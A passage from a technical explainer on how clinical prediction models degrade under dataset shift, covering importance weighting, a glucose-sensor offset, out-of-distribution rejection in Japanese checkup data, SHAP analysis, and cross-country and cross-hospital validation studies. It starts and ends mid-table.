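| Gradient boosting | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4.0%, 4.0% | 4.3%, 5.0% |

In these data, sepsis is fairly common after long delays and most common in patients who go straight to intensive care. The logistic regression fits the overall trend, in which risk falls as the delay gets shorter, so it predicts the lowest risk for the patients whose risk is highest. The source group has too few of these patients for the error to show up in the totals, but they are the majority in the target group, where the model ranks patients no better than chance.

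Gradient boosting does much better because it has learned the rise in risk at short delays. It still predicts about 15% fewer cases than occur, so the tutorial overstates its performance by describing it as not degrading at all. Both models also rank patients poorly in the source group, so neither would be much use in practice.

### Importance weighting

If a model is too simple to be right everywhere, its developers can at least use importance weighting to make it as accurate as possible for the patients at the target site. Write p(x) for the share of source patients with inputs x, q(x) for the share at the target, and L for the error of a prediction. The average error at the target site is

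Σₓ q(x) × Σᵧ P(y|x) × L(y, f(x))

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

Σₓ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × Σᵧ P(y|x) × L(y, f(x))

This is an average over source patients in which each patient is weighted by q(x)/p(x), the importance weight. The derivation assumes that P(Y|X) is the same at both sites and that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. Calculating the weights requires input data from the target site but no outcomes.

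In the move from A to B, a person with a high HbA1c gets a weight of 0.10/0.30, or a third, and anyone else gets 0.90/0.70, or about 1.29. In a sample of 1,000 from A, the 300 people with a high HbA1c then count as 100, and the other 700 count as 900. With these weights, the model's average squared error at A is 0.034, the same as its error at B. Researchers could therefore estimate the model's performance at B before they had any outcomes from B.

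Retraining the toy model with these weights doesn't change its predictions. Everyone with a high HbA1c has the same weight, so the share of that group with diabetes is still 20%. Weights make a lasting difference only if the model is misspecified, meaning that none of the candidate functions equals the true P(Y|X). For example, a model that gives everyone the same risk predicts 7.4% when trained on A's records without weights. With weights, it predicts 3.8%, the best single figure for B.

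Shimodaira proved the general result in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In very large samples, q(x)/p(x) is the best weight for a misspecified model, but equal weights are best for a correctly specified one. In moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two.

In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) explains why a correct model doesn't need the weights. Suppose we measure error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. At any x, the true risk has the lowest expected log loss, so a candidate function that gives the true risk at every x is the best candidate for any mix of patients. With a misspecified model, smaller errors at some inputs mean larger errors at others, and the best compromise depends on which patients are common.

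Shimodaira compared equal weights only with other weighting schemes, and only in the limit of large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, went further. They proved that, for a broad class of correctly specified models, no method of any kind can improve on ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Above a certain sample size n, the extra error at the target is at most proportional to

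Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information at the source and target, which measures how much the data reveal about the model's parameters. For the toy model, the numerator is simply the sum of q(x)/p(x) over the two HbA1c groups. It is 2 if there is no shift, 1.6 for a move from A to B, and 3.8 for a move from B to A. Even without any bias to correct, then, moving from B to A roughly doubles the error that comes from having a limited sample.

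These results apply to models with a fixed number of parameters. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that for kernel methods, which are more flexible, unweighted training can be provably worse than the best alternative. They also proved that weighting is the best method in certain misspecified cases if the weights have an upper limit.

### What weighting costs

Large weights make a model depend on a few people. Suppose 1% of people at the source and 30% at the target have a high HbA1c. In a source sample of 1,000, ten people have a high HbA1c, and each gets a weight of 30. For the model that gives everyone the same risk, each of those ten who has diabetes adds 3 percentage points to the predicted risk. If two of them have diabetes, as expected, the model predicts the correct risk of 7.4%. If three do by chance, it predicts 10.4%.

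Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, study a common compromise: raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 counts everyone equally, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 30 shrinks to about 5.5. The best value depends on how far the sites differ, how noisy the outcomes are and how wrong the model is, so Zhang and colleagues average models fitted with many values of λ instead of choosing one. They also prove that if a linear model is correct, unweighted ordinary least squares has a lower expected error at the target than any other of these combinations.

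Weighting on irrelevant inputs also makes estimates less precise. Suppose someone at A calculates weights from both HbA1c and height, although height is irrelevant to the risk. Because 50% of people at A are tall and 90% at B are, each tall person counts nine times as much as each short one. The 300 people with a high HbA1c now provide only as much information as 183 equally weighted people would, and the standard error of their estimated risk rises from 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

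Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculate how quickly error grows as irrelevant inputs shift. In their example, each such input multiplies the main part of the model's excess error by 1 + τ²/3, where τ, between −1 and 1, measures the size of the shift. One input with τ = 0.9 increases that part by 27%, and ten multiply it by almost 11.

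Their remedy is to train the model to compress the inputs into a few numbers that keep the predictive information, then calculate weights from those numbers. On an artificial dataset called Moon, accuracy was 84.8% with compression and no weights, 81.6% with compression and ordinary weights, and 91.1% with weights calculated from the compressed inputs. The new method also performed best on the other five datasets. But it depends on the compression keeping everything relevant. If the compression discards an input that affects risk, patients with the same compressed inputs may have different risks at the two sites.

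Experiments with data from real people mostly agree with the theory. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who smoked, and tested them on 9,000. When the two groups had different age distributions, weighting improved a linear model but made gradient boosting worse. Gradient boosting outperformed the linear model with or without the shift, so choosing a simpler model is not a good way to guard against covariate shift. Dockès and colleagues recommend always testing the model without weighting as well, since this can work better when the model is flexible.

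*Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in students' maths scores, where a flexible model did better without weights than with any of the weighting schemes tested. In *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), unweighted training generally did well, but it failed when the researchers deliberately used a linear model that could not fit the data. In that case, every weighting method improved the results substantially. Trials of weighting between real hospitals are a harder test because P(Y|X) may change too.

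Developers rarely know whether their model is correctly specified, but they can look for signs of misspecification in the source data. Zhang and colleagues show that if a linear model is correct, every value of λ leads to the same coefficients apart from chance, so a large difference between the weighted and unweighted coefficients suggests that the model is misspecified. Developers can also check calibration among the source patients who most resemble the target patients. In the sepsis example, a plot of the source group shows the rise in risk at short delays that the logistic regression missed.

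### A glucose sensor that reads too high

All of this assumes that a recorded value means the same thing at both sites. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that assumption fails. The model it studies uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor to predict whether the blood glucose of someone with type 1 diabetes will fall below 70 mg/dL in the next hour. The data came from 225 adults whose sensors took a reading every five minutes for about six months. The model calculates 29 inputs from these readings, and the most important inputs are the current reading and its rate of change.

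On people it had not been trained on, the model had an AUROC of 0.946. At a threshold of 50%, its sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 85%. However, its outputs were not calibrated risks. Low glucose followed only 4.7% of the readings, so these figures imply that about 22% of the alarms were correct. If the outputs had been calibrated, at least half of the alarms would have been correct.

To simulate a change of sensor, Leung and colleagues added 20 mg/dL to the glucose readings in a sample of 100,000 and kept the true outcomes. The AUROC hardly changed, but sensitivity dropped significantly. The model can still rank people because adding the same amount to every reading mostly preserves their order. But a higher reading usually means a lower risk, so the predictions fall and fewer reach 50%. Someone whose glucose is really 80 gets the prediction for someone at 100, and may get no warning.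 The model makes no prediction for recorded readings below 70, so the offset also brings into the test some people whose glucose is already too low.

Leung and colleagues classify the offset as concept shift, because the risk at a given recorded reading has changed. Sensitivity also fell between sites A and B in the diabetes example, even though every predicted risk was still correct, so a fall in sensitivity doesn't show whether the predicted risks have become wrong.

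The size of the input shift was a poor guide to how much performance fell. Leung and colleagues measured the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and averaged it over all the inputs. The 20 mg/dL offset scored 0.020. Periods of highly variable glucose scored 0.042, but the AUROC and specificity held steady and sensitivity rose. Weeks in which people used the sensor only 10–20% of the time scored 0.053, and performance did not clearly fall until use dropped below 10%. Correcting for sample size does not change the order. Low sensor use mainly distorts the weekly averages, which add little to the predictions, and leaves the current reading and its rate of change intact.

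## What happened when checkup models moved between regions?

In *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem in Early Disease Onset*, Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues (2024) trained models on checkup data from Hirosaki and tested them on data from Wakayama. As a remedy, they also tried making no prediction for people who looked too unlike the Hirosaki participants. The results below are from the 2024 preprint; *Scientific Reports* published the final version in June 2025.

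### Two sets of checkups

Both sets of records come from research projects that collect far more than an ordinary checkup, with over 2,000 items on subjects such as blood, diet, sleep and work. The Hirosaki records run from 2005 to 2020, and the Wakayama records cover 2018 and 2019. The projects share 383 items. Tosaki and colleagues kept 334 of them, leaving out those with too many missing values.

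| | Hirosaki | Wakayama |
|---|---|---|
| Checkup records | 15,454 | 1,531 |
| Average age | 55.6 | 65.3 |
| Women | 61% | 56% |
| Body mass index | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| HbA1c | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Blood glucose (mg/dL) | 90.3 | 95.7 |
| Kidney function (eGFR) | 79.9 | 66.3 |
| Haemoglobin (g/dL) | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Haematocrit | 43.6% | 41.9% |
| Sleep disturbed by toilet visits at least three times a week | 9.5% | 37.6% |

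Some of these differences are expected when one group is ten years older than the other. Kidney function declines with age, and older people get up more often at night.

The blood counts are harder to explain by age. Haemoglobin is the same at both sites, but haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, is lower in Wakayama because the average red cell there measures 93.2 femtolitres, compared with 96.1 at the other site. Red cells usually get slightly larger with age, so the older group should have the larger cells. Laboratory practice is a plausible cause, since analysers differ and red cells swell if a sample sits too long before testing. Tosaki and colleagues tested every item for a difference between the sites but did not try to separate differences in people from differences in measurement.

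The three models use XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, to predict whether a person will develop diabetes, dyslipidaemia (abnormal blood fats) or hypertension within a year. A person counted as having diabetes if they had an HbA1c of at least 6.5%, had a fasting glucose of at least 126 mg/dL, or were being treated with diabetes drugs. Each model uses 20 of the 334 items. The diabetes model's items include HbA1c, glucose, kidney function, red cell size, and estimates of how much fried food, chicken and pickled greens a person eats.

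### A fall measured on twelve cases

All three models had a lower AUROC in Wakayama than in cross-validation at Hirosaki.

| | Diabetes | Dyslipidaemia | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirosaki: new cases, others | 258, 10,101 | 1,508, 3,093 | 1,139, 5,510 |
| Wakayama: new cases, others | 12, 300 | 22, 71 | 33, 146 |
| AUROC in Wakayama | 0.80 | 0.70 | about 0.81 |
| Fall from Hirosaki | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

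Wakayama had very few new cases. A standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.95 for diabetes and 0.57 to 0.83 for dyslipidaemia. Both intervals include the Hirosaki figure. The models may well rank people less accurately in Wakayama, but these data don't rule out equal accuracy.

The Hirosaki figures may also be too high. With 15,454 records over 16 years, many people must appear several times. If the cross-validation split records rather than people, the models were tested partly on people whose records were also in the training data. If Tosaki and colleagues chose the 20 items using all the Hirosaki data before cross-validating, the test data also influenced that choice. Either problem would make the AUROC fall on any new group of people, even without dataset shift.

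An AUROC also falls when the people at the target site are harder to rank by risk, so even a real fall would not show that the predicted risks are wrong. Calibration would help to show whether they are, but the study's measures are the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve.

### The reject option

A model with a reject option can withhold a prediction. Older versions do this when the predicted risk is too close to the decision threshold. Tosaki and colleagues' version, ODROP, does it when a person's inputs look unlike the training data. A separate detector gives each person an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and the disease model makes predictions only for people whose score is below a cutoff.

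Their preferred detector is a variational autoencoder, or VAE. It is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a person's 334 inputs into 75 numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the 334 inputs from those 75. In a plain autoencoder the 75 numbers are fixed for each person. In a variational one the encoder gives a range for each number and the decoder works from a random draw within it, which forces the networks to treat similar people similarly. Training uses only Hirosaki records and needs no information about who fell ill. The OOD score is the reconstruction error

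Σₗ (xₗ − x̂ₗ)²

where xₗ is the person's value for item l, x̂ₗ is the rebuilt value, and the sum runs over all 334 items.

Seventy-five numbers can't hold everything about a person, so the networks rely on patterns that recur in the Hirosaki data. Suppose there are only two inputs, HbA1c and glucose, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and that in Hirosaki they are always equal. A simple autoencoder could then store only their average and return it twice. Values of 1 and 1 come back as 1 and 1, with an error of 0. Values of 2 and 0 also come back as 1 and 1, with an error of (2 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. The score is high because the combination is unusual, although neither value is extreme.

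To find out whether rejection helps, Tosaki and colleagues drew a rejection curve:

1. They scored everyone in the Wakayama test data.
2. They set the threshold so high that it rejected nobody, and calculated the disease model's AUROC.
3. They lowered the threshold a little, so that it rejected the people with the highest scores, and calculated the AUROC for the rest.
4. They repeated this until they had rejected 40% of people, and plotted the AUROC against the share rejected.

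The curve goes up if the detector rejects people whom the model ranks inaccurately. They also calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the share of people rejected and the AUROC. This correlation is 1 if every further rejection raises the AUROC and −1 if every one lowers it.

With the VAE, the AUROC for diabetes rose from 0.80 to a peak of 0.90 when 31.1% of people (97 of 312) were left out. For dyslipidaemia, it rose from 0.70 to 0.76 with 34% left out. For hypertension, it stayed close to its starting value.

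### Could the gain be chance?

Rejection changes who counts towards the AUROC without improving anyone's prediction, and with only 12 cases of diabetes, rejecting a few people can change the AUROC a lot. The model ranks each person who develops diabetes above some share of the people who don't, and the AUROC is the average of these shares. With 12 cases, an AUROC of 0.80 means that the shares add up to 9.6. If the detector rejects two people who later developed diabetes, and the model had ranked each of them above only 30% of the people who didn't, the remaining ten shares add up to 9.0 and the AUROC rises to 0.90.

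With so few cases, leaving out 31% of people at random would typically move the AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction. For dyslipidaemia, leaving out 34% at random would have a similar effect, nearly as large as the gain of 0.06. The diabetes gain is about twice what chance would typically produce at a single point on the curve. But 0.90 is the curve's highest point, and Tosaki and colleagues found it using the same outcomes they used to measure the gain. A clinic in Wakayama would have to choose its threshold before anyone fell ill, so it would probably do less well.

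Tosaki and colleagues also ran the procedure within Hirosaki, with no change of site. The best detector for each disease raised the AUROC by 0.015 for diabetes, 0.017 for dyslipidaemia and 0.021 for hypertension, while rejecting between 24% and 38% of people. So rejecting unusual people seems to help slightly even when the training and test data come from the same place.

The gains in Wakayama were several times larger than in Hirosaki. This could be because the detector was finding people affected by dataset shift, but it could also be chance. Wakayama had 12 new cases of diabetes and Hirosaki had 258. Fewer cases make the curve noisier, and a noisier curve tends to have a higher peak. Comparing the results with those from many random rejections of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

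Even if the gain is real, its value depends on what happens to the people who get no prediction. A clinic could offer all 97 of them a glucose test. If it sends them home instead, it may miss the same people the model would have missed, even though the model's published AUROC looks better. Tosaki and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't give everyone a result.

### The other four detectors

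The VAE uses only the inputs. The other four detectors use neural networks trained on the Hirosaki data to predict the disease, so each disease needs its own networks.

Two of the methods train five networks that differ only in their random starting point and measure how much the networks disagree. The simpler one, "ensemble std", takes the standard deviation of the five predicted risks. The other, "ensemble epistemic", uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest, at 1 bit, for a predicted risk of 50%. It subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. If two networks both predict 50%, the score is 1 − 1 = 0, because they agree. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47, so the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

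The energy score comes from research on images. It uses the two raw outputs of a single network, one for "disease" and one for "no disease", and is high when both are low. GEM, short for Gaussian mixture based energy measurement, builds on the same idea but measures how far a person lies from the average case and the average non-case in the network's internal representation.

| Detector | Effect of rejection on the AUROC in Wakayama |
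|---|---|
| VAE | Rises for diabetes and dyslipidaemia, about level for hypertension |
| Ensemble std | Rises steadily only for hypertension |
| Ensemble epistemic | Rises steadily only for hypertension, to 0.875; for dyslipidaemia it needs more rejections than the VAE |
| Energy | No improvement for any disease |
| GEM | Worse than energy |

Tosaki and colleagues conclude that the VAE is the best choice. One detector serves all three diseases, and Hirosaki can send it to Wakayama without sharing any records. But the ranking depends on the performance measure. They also used the area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC), which summarises the share of flagged people who get the disease as the threshold changes. By that measure, rejection with the energy and epistemic scores tended to help for all three diseases. The epistemic score gave the largest gain, although it didn't maintain its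 peak performance as well as the VAE did.

PRAUC depends on how common the disease is. A model that ranks people at random has an expected PRAUC about equal to the share of people who get the disease. For dyslipidaemia, that share was 33% in the Hirosaki data and 24% in the Wakayama data, so some of the 0.253 fall in PRAUC between the sites would have happened even if the model had ranked people equally well. A detector can likewise raise PRAUC just by rejecting mostly people who stay healthy.

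The VAE may have done poorly for hypertension because its score adds up errors over 334 items, while each disease model uses only 20. Someone can get a high score because of unusual answers about sleep, which may have nothing to do with the prediction. The items outside the 20 might still carry useful information, for example about a difference in laboratories that also affects the 20, but the score doesn't give more weight to the inputs that matter for blood pressure.

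### Earlier tests of such detectors

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested many OOD detectors on the records of American intensive-care patients, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) gave guidelines for such tests, using records from an intensive-care unit in Amsterdam. Tosaki and colleagues are therefore mistaken in describing their later study as the first to apply OOD detection to actual health and medical data.

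The earlier work gives some support for choosing an autoencoder. Ulmer and his co-authors multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 to imitate a crude data error. Most of the methods based on a network's uncertainty did worse than chance at spotting the corrupted records, and they got worse as the errors grew. An autoencoder and a related statistical method were among the few exceptions. Every method performed poorly at recognising real groups of patients, such as people of a different ethnicity or with a diagnosis missing from the training data, except for newborns, who were easy to recognise.

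*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) included a VAE in a larger comparison. Here the AUROC describes the detector and is the chance that a random outsider gets a higher OOD score than a random patient like those in the training data. The VAE's AUROC was 0.96 and 0.998 when the outsiders came from a different intensive-care database. It was 0.50 and 0.57, at or near chance, when the VAE was trained on patients over 70 and the outsiders were younger patients from the same database.

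Age is one of the biggest differences between Hirosaki and Wakayama. The benchmark suggests that a VAE may respond less to who the patients are than to how a site measures and records them, though the two databases also differ in their patients. If so, it might detect people whose blood was tested on a different analyser but often miss people who are merely older. That could be an advantage, since covariate shift in age doesn't necessarily make predictions wrong. But Tosaki and colleagues didn't report which items caused the high scores, so this remains a guess.

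Their study adds a rejection curve to these benchmarks. The curve addresses the problem of finding people for whom a model fails, which matters more to a clinic than telling two groups apart.

### Sorting shifts by SHAP values

Tosaki and colleagues also wanted to know which differences between the sites affect the predictions. They used SHAP values, which divide a model's output for one person among the inputs.

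The toy diabetes model has only one input, HbA1c, so its SHAP value is the model's prediction for a person minus the average prediction, which is 7.4% at site A. Someone with a high HbA1c gets a prediction of 20%, so the SHAP value is 20 − 7.4 = +12.6 percentage points. Someone with a low HbA1c gets 2%, so the value is 2 − 7.4 = −5.4 points.

When a model has several inputs, the effect of one can depend on which others are already known, so SHAP averages its effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model predicts 5% on average, but for one person it predicts 15% given only their HbA1c, 9% given only their glucose, and 25% given both. If HbA1c comes first, it adds 10 points and glucose adds another 10. If glucose comes first, it adds 4 points and HbA1c adds 16. The averages are 13 points for HbA1c and 7 for glucose, which add up to the difference between 5% and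 25%.

Tosaki and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the people in Wakayama who developed diabetes within a year. They then grouped these people by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They clustered the 20 inputs the same way.

The inputs fell into two clusters, one with large SHAP values, most notably for HbA1c, and one with small values. The people also fell into two groups based on the SHAP value of their HbA1c, and these groups largely matched the people the VAE had accepted and rejected. The rejected people had lower HbA1c. For hypertension, where the labels came from the epistemic score, the group with low SHAP values for systolic blood pressure also seemed to match the rejected people.

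From this, Tosaki and colleagues conclude that some dataset shifts, including the HbA1c shift, considerably affect predictions and others don't. They hope the distinction will help sites decide which measuring instruments to standardise. They present it as a discovery, although other researchers had already compared distributions of SHAP values to look for harmful shift.

This conclusion is partly right, because a shift in an input can't change a model's predictions much if the model barely responds to that input. For example, average kidney function is almost a standard deviation lower in Wakayama, but it had small SHAP values in the diabetes model. A comparison of averages alone would have put it near the top of the list of problems.

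### Contribution is not error

The claim that the clustering identifies harmful shifts is harder to accept, because SHAP values describe how the model reached its output and are calculated without the true risk. The toy model shows how misleading it can be to judge harm from them. The table uses site A's average prediction as the baseline throughout.

| | A (source) | B (covariate shift) | C (label shift) |
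|---|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value of HbA1c (percentage points) | 0 | −3.6 | +0.7 |
| Average predicted risk | 7.4% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Share with diabetes | 7.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |

SHAP values change more at site B than at site C, even though every predicted risk is correct at B and the model predicts barely half of the cases at C. A person with a high HbA1c has the same SHAP value at all three sites, although the true risk is 35% at C instead of 20%.

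The clustering also included only people who developed diabetes, which causes a further problem. A model that relies on HbA1c will give a low risk to anyone whose HbA1c is low, and it will look wrong if that person then develops diabetes. Such people exist in every region. Some are diagnosed through their glucose or through treatment, without an HbA1c of 6.5%, and others worsen quickly. Clustering the 258 new cases in Hirosaki in the same way might well produce the same two groups, with no dataset shift.

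Checking whether the model is wrong for people with a low HbA1c in Wakayama also requires data on those who stayed healthy. If the model predicts a 2% risk for each of 100 such people and two develop diabetes, its prediction matches the group's outcome, even though the two cases look like failures on their own. If ten develop diabetes, the risk for people with the same inputs does differ between regions. Wakayama's 12 cases are too few to check this in any detail.

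Another possible explanation for the higher AUROC is that the VAE removed cases that were hard to rank, whether or not the move from Hirosaki had affected their data. New cases with a low HbA1c are the hardest for the model to rank, and the rejected cases had low HbA1c.

Average HbA1c is only 0.1 percentage points higher in Wakayama, and the rejected cases had lower values than the accepted ones, so a general shift in HbA1c doesn't explain the pattern. The results don't support a particular remedy either. Both sites report HbA1c on the same international scale, so a difference in units is unlikely, but measurements from two laboratories can still differ slightly. As with the heart monitors in the sepsis example, standardising helps only if the measurements differ. Sending some of the same blood samples to both laboratories would test this more directly than clustering.

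### Hypertension in South Korea and Japan

Studies that have tested checkup models across countries have used large samples. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for Incident Hypertension Based on Regular Health Checkup Data*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2024) used records of 244,814 South Koreans to build a model that predicts hypertension within five years. They tested it on 1,296,649 people insured through Japanese health insurance associations. Nobody in either group had a diagnosis of hypertension or a blood pressure of 140/90 or more at the start.

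The final model combines logistic regression with AdaBoost, which adds up many simple decision rules. Its AUROC was 0.90 on Koreans it had not been trained on and 0.82 in Japan. At the same threshold, the model missed about a fifth of future cases in South Korea (sensitivity 81%) and more than a third in Japan (64%), while specificity rose from 82% to 85%. With more than a million people in the test, chance can't explain these differences.

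Hwang and colleagues tested six types of model separately, and some lost much more than others.

| Model | AUROC, South Korea | AUROC, Japan | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| AdaBoost | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Gradient boosting machine | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| LightGBM | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

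The people and the change of country are the same in every row, so the size of the fall in performance depends on the model as well as on the shift. The simplest model's performance fell least, whereas flexible models usually held up better than simple ones in the experiments with covariate shift alone. The flexible models here may have learned patterns peculiar to the Korean data, but the result doesn't prove this because the developers also tuned each model differently.

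The Japanese group was younger than the South Korean group, with an average age of 42.5 compared with 47.0, and had a higher share of men (58% compared with 48%). Average systolic pressure was almost identical. Age and diastolic pressure were the model's most important inputs, so a younger population would tend to get lower predictions, and that alone could lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

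The inputs also differ in form. The Korean data record physical activity at five levels and smoking at three, while the Japanese data record both as yes or no. The description of the Japanese group omits household income and region of residence, two of the model's 18 inputs. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the Japanese data have a more limited set of variables.

Label shift alone cannot explain these results, because it leaves sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC unchanged, and all three changed. The rates of hypertension were also similar. The figures for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that 5.6% of the Japanese group developed it, compared with 6.1% in South Korea.

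These results don't show how much of the shift is covariate shift and how much is concept shift. Hwang and colleagues found that age, blood pressure, body mass index and the other main risk factors raised the risk in both countries. This is reassuring, but it concerns only the direction of each effect. In the toy example, a high HbA1c raises the risk of diabetes at both sites A and C, but the model is still badly wrong at C.

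The training method distorts the model's calibration, which would normally give a further clue. Only one person in 16 in the Korean data developed hypertension, so Hwang and colleagues added artificial cases made by interpolating between real ones. This deliberate label shift makes the disease look more common than it is, so the model's outputs are not realistic risks, even in South Korea, unless someone corrects them afterwards.

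### Dyslipidaemia in three countries

In *Machine Learning Prediction Model for Dyslipidemia and Its Association With Atherothrombotic Events*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a cohort of 471,650 South Koreans to predict a diagnosis of dyslipidaemia within five years, then tested it on 7.3 million people in Japan and 408,725 participants in UK Biobank. They chose the decision threshold in South Korea and did not change it for the other two countries. In the table of results, precision means positive predictive value, and the last row is calculated from the other figures.

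| | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got a diagnosis | about 20% | about 20% | about 5% |
| AUROC | 0.783 | 0.744 | 0.687 |
| Sensitivity | 74.1% | 81.9% | 79.5% |
| Specificity | 69.0% | 40.9% | 22.7% |
| Precision | 37.9% | 27.2% | 5.07% |
| People flagged | 40% | 64% | 77% |

The model is almost useless in the United Kingdom at this threshold. It flags about three-quarters of the participants, and those it flags are hardly more likely to get a diagnosis than anyone else. It ranks participants by risk less accurately than in South Korea but still much better than chance, so a higher threshold would work better.

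Kim, Kim and colleagues attribute the low British precision to the lower prevalence and the fixed threshold. Prevalence explains a large part of it. If prevalence had dropped to 5% while sensitivity and specificity stayed at their Korean values, precision would have been about 11%. The much lower specificity explains the rest of the fall, from 11% to 5%. Prevalence was about the same in Japan as in South Korea, so it can't explain Japan's lower precision.

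As with hypertension, the changes in AUROC and specificity rule out pure label shift. There are also specific reasons to suspect that recorded risk for patients with the same inputs differed between the countries.

One is the outcome, a diagnosis code in a person's records, not a blood test. The Korean and Japanese codes come from insurance claims, which cover much of routine care. Kim, Kim and colleagues suspect that the British records miss more cases. Countries also differ in how often they screen people and at what cholesterol level doctors start treatment, so two people with identical blood fats could have different chances of a diagnosis. UK Biobank's participants are also volunteers who are healthier than average, so some of the low prevalence is probably real.

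Differences in follow-up could also make the model appear to overestimate risk in the Japanese data, even if its predictions were right. People without a diagnosis counted as non-cases even if they had less than five years of follow-up. The Korean checkups took place between 2009 and 2013, with follow-up to the end of 2017, so most people had nearly the full five years. The Japanese data include checkups up to June 2024, so people who joined late had little time to get a diagnosis.

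The inputs also had to be recoded. Where a dataset recorded physical activity only as yes or no, "no" became "never" and "yes" became at least one session a week. This could matter a great deal, because smoking, physical activity and alcohol had the largest SHAP values in the model, ahead of all the blood tests.

That ranking is suspicious. Among the Koreans, 74% of those who later got a diagnosis never exercised, compared with 77% of the others, and current smokers were less common among the cases. Triglycerides differed far more, averaging 163 mg/dL in the cases and 123 in the others. The ranking may result from the artificial cases that Kim, Kim and colleagues added by interpolating between real ones, after coding categories as numbers. A case halfway between a non-smoker coded 0 and a former smoker coded 1 would be coded 0.5, a value no real person can have. A model could learn that such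 values always mean disease, and SHAP would then rank smoking highly because it contributes to the output, whatever its real connection with blood fats. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to check by retraining without the artificial cases.

Unlike Hwang and colleagues, the dyslipidaemia team measured calibration. The model overestimated risk in the United Kingdom, and a simple adjustment of its outputs to the British data largely corrected this while leaving the AUROC almost unchanged. The overestimation could arise because fewer British cases enter the records or because the volunteers are healthier in ways that the inputs don't capture. The adjustment changes the overall level of predicted risk, so it can be made without knowing which explanation is true.

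Neither study separates the kinds of shift, though both had enough data to try. With over a million Japanese records, researchers could match Koreans and Japanese on age, sex, blood pressure and body mass index, then compare the share in each country who developed hypertension. If the shares matched, covariate shift would be the likelier explanation for the lower AUROC. If they didn't, the risk at the same inputs would differ between the countries, and researchers would then need to find out whether the cause was the people, the measurements or the way doctors record a diagnosis.

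## What happens when a model moves between hospitals?

The hypertension and dyslipidaemia models moved between countries, so the people, the laboratories and the rules for recording a diagnosis all changed at once. Hospitals in one city, run by one health system, should be an easier test. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tests models across four Boston hospitals that belong to Mass General Brigham and share a central registry of records.

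### Psychiatric readmission at four Boston hospitals

The data cover 52,237 hospital stays by adults with a mood or psychotic disorder, although the counts for the four hospitals add up to 51,076. The models predict whether a patient will return to hospital for any reason within 30 days of discharge. Their inputs are age, sex, race, length of stay, and any diagnosis of psychosis, mood disorder, anxiety or substance use disorder.

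At each hospital, Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on about three-quarters of the data and kept the rest for testing. They cut the training sets to the same size, so no model had the advantage of more data, and averaged the results over 100 random cuts. They then tested each model at its own hospital and at the other three.

Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

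F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The average F1 was 0.661 when models stayed at their own hospital and 0.616 when they moved.

F1 scores are hard to compare across hospitals because they depend on how common the outcome is. A model that flags everyone scores 0.60 at Massachusetts General, where 43% of stays end in readmission, but 0.35 at Faulkner Hospital, where 21% do. The reported averages are also suspiciously high. Three of the hospitals had AUROCs of 0.6 or less, and a model that ranks patients so poorly would normally have an F1 of 0.35 to 0.5 at those hospitals' readmission rates. Ren and colleagues may have averaged the F1 scores for patients who were and weren't readmitted, which would raise the result.

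At Massachusetts General, the local logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.678 and the local random forest 0.736. The local models at the other three hospitals predicted poorly even where they were trained, so the study provides little evidence about how moving affects a good model. Ren and colleagues conclude that each hospital needs its own model for reliable predictions, but having one didn't make predictions reliable at those three.

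### Does a longer stay raise or lower the risk?

The logistic regressions show how each input relates to readmission at each hospital. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of readmission change when an input goes up by one unit and the others stay the same. The last row of the table applies the odds ratio for length of stay to a patient with a 30% risk.

| | Massachusetts General | McLean | Brigham and Women's | Faulkner |
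|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 18,772 | 29,845 | 1,406 | 1,053 |
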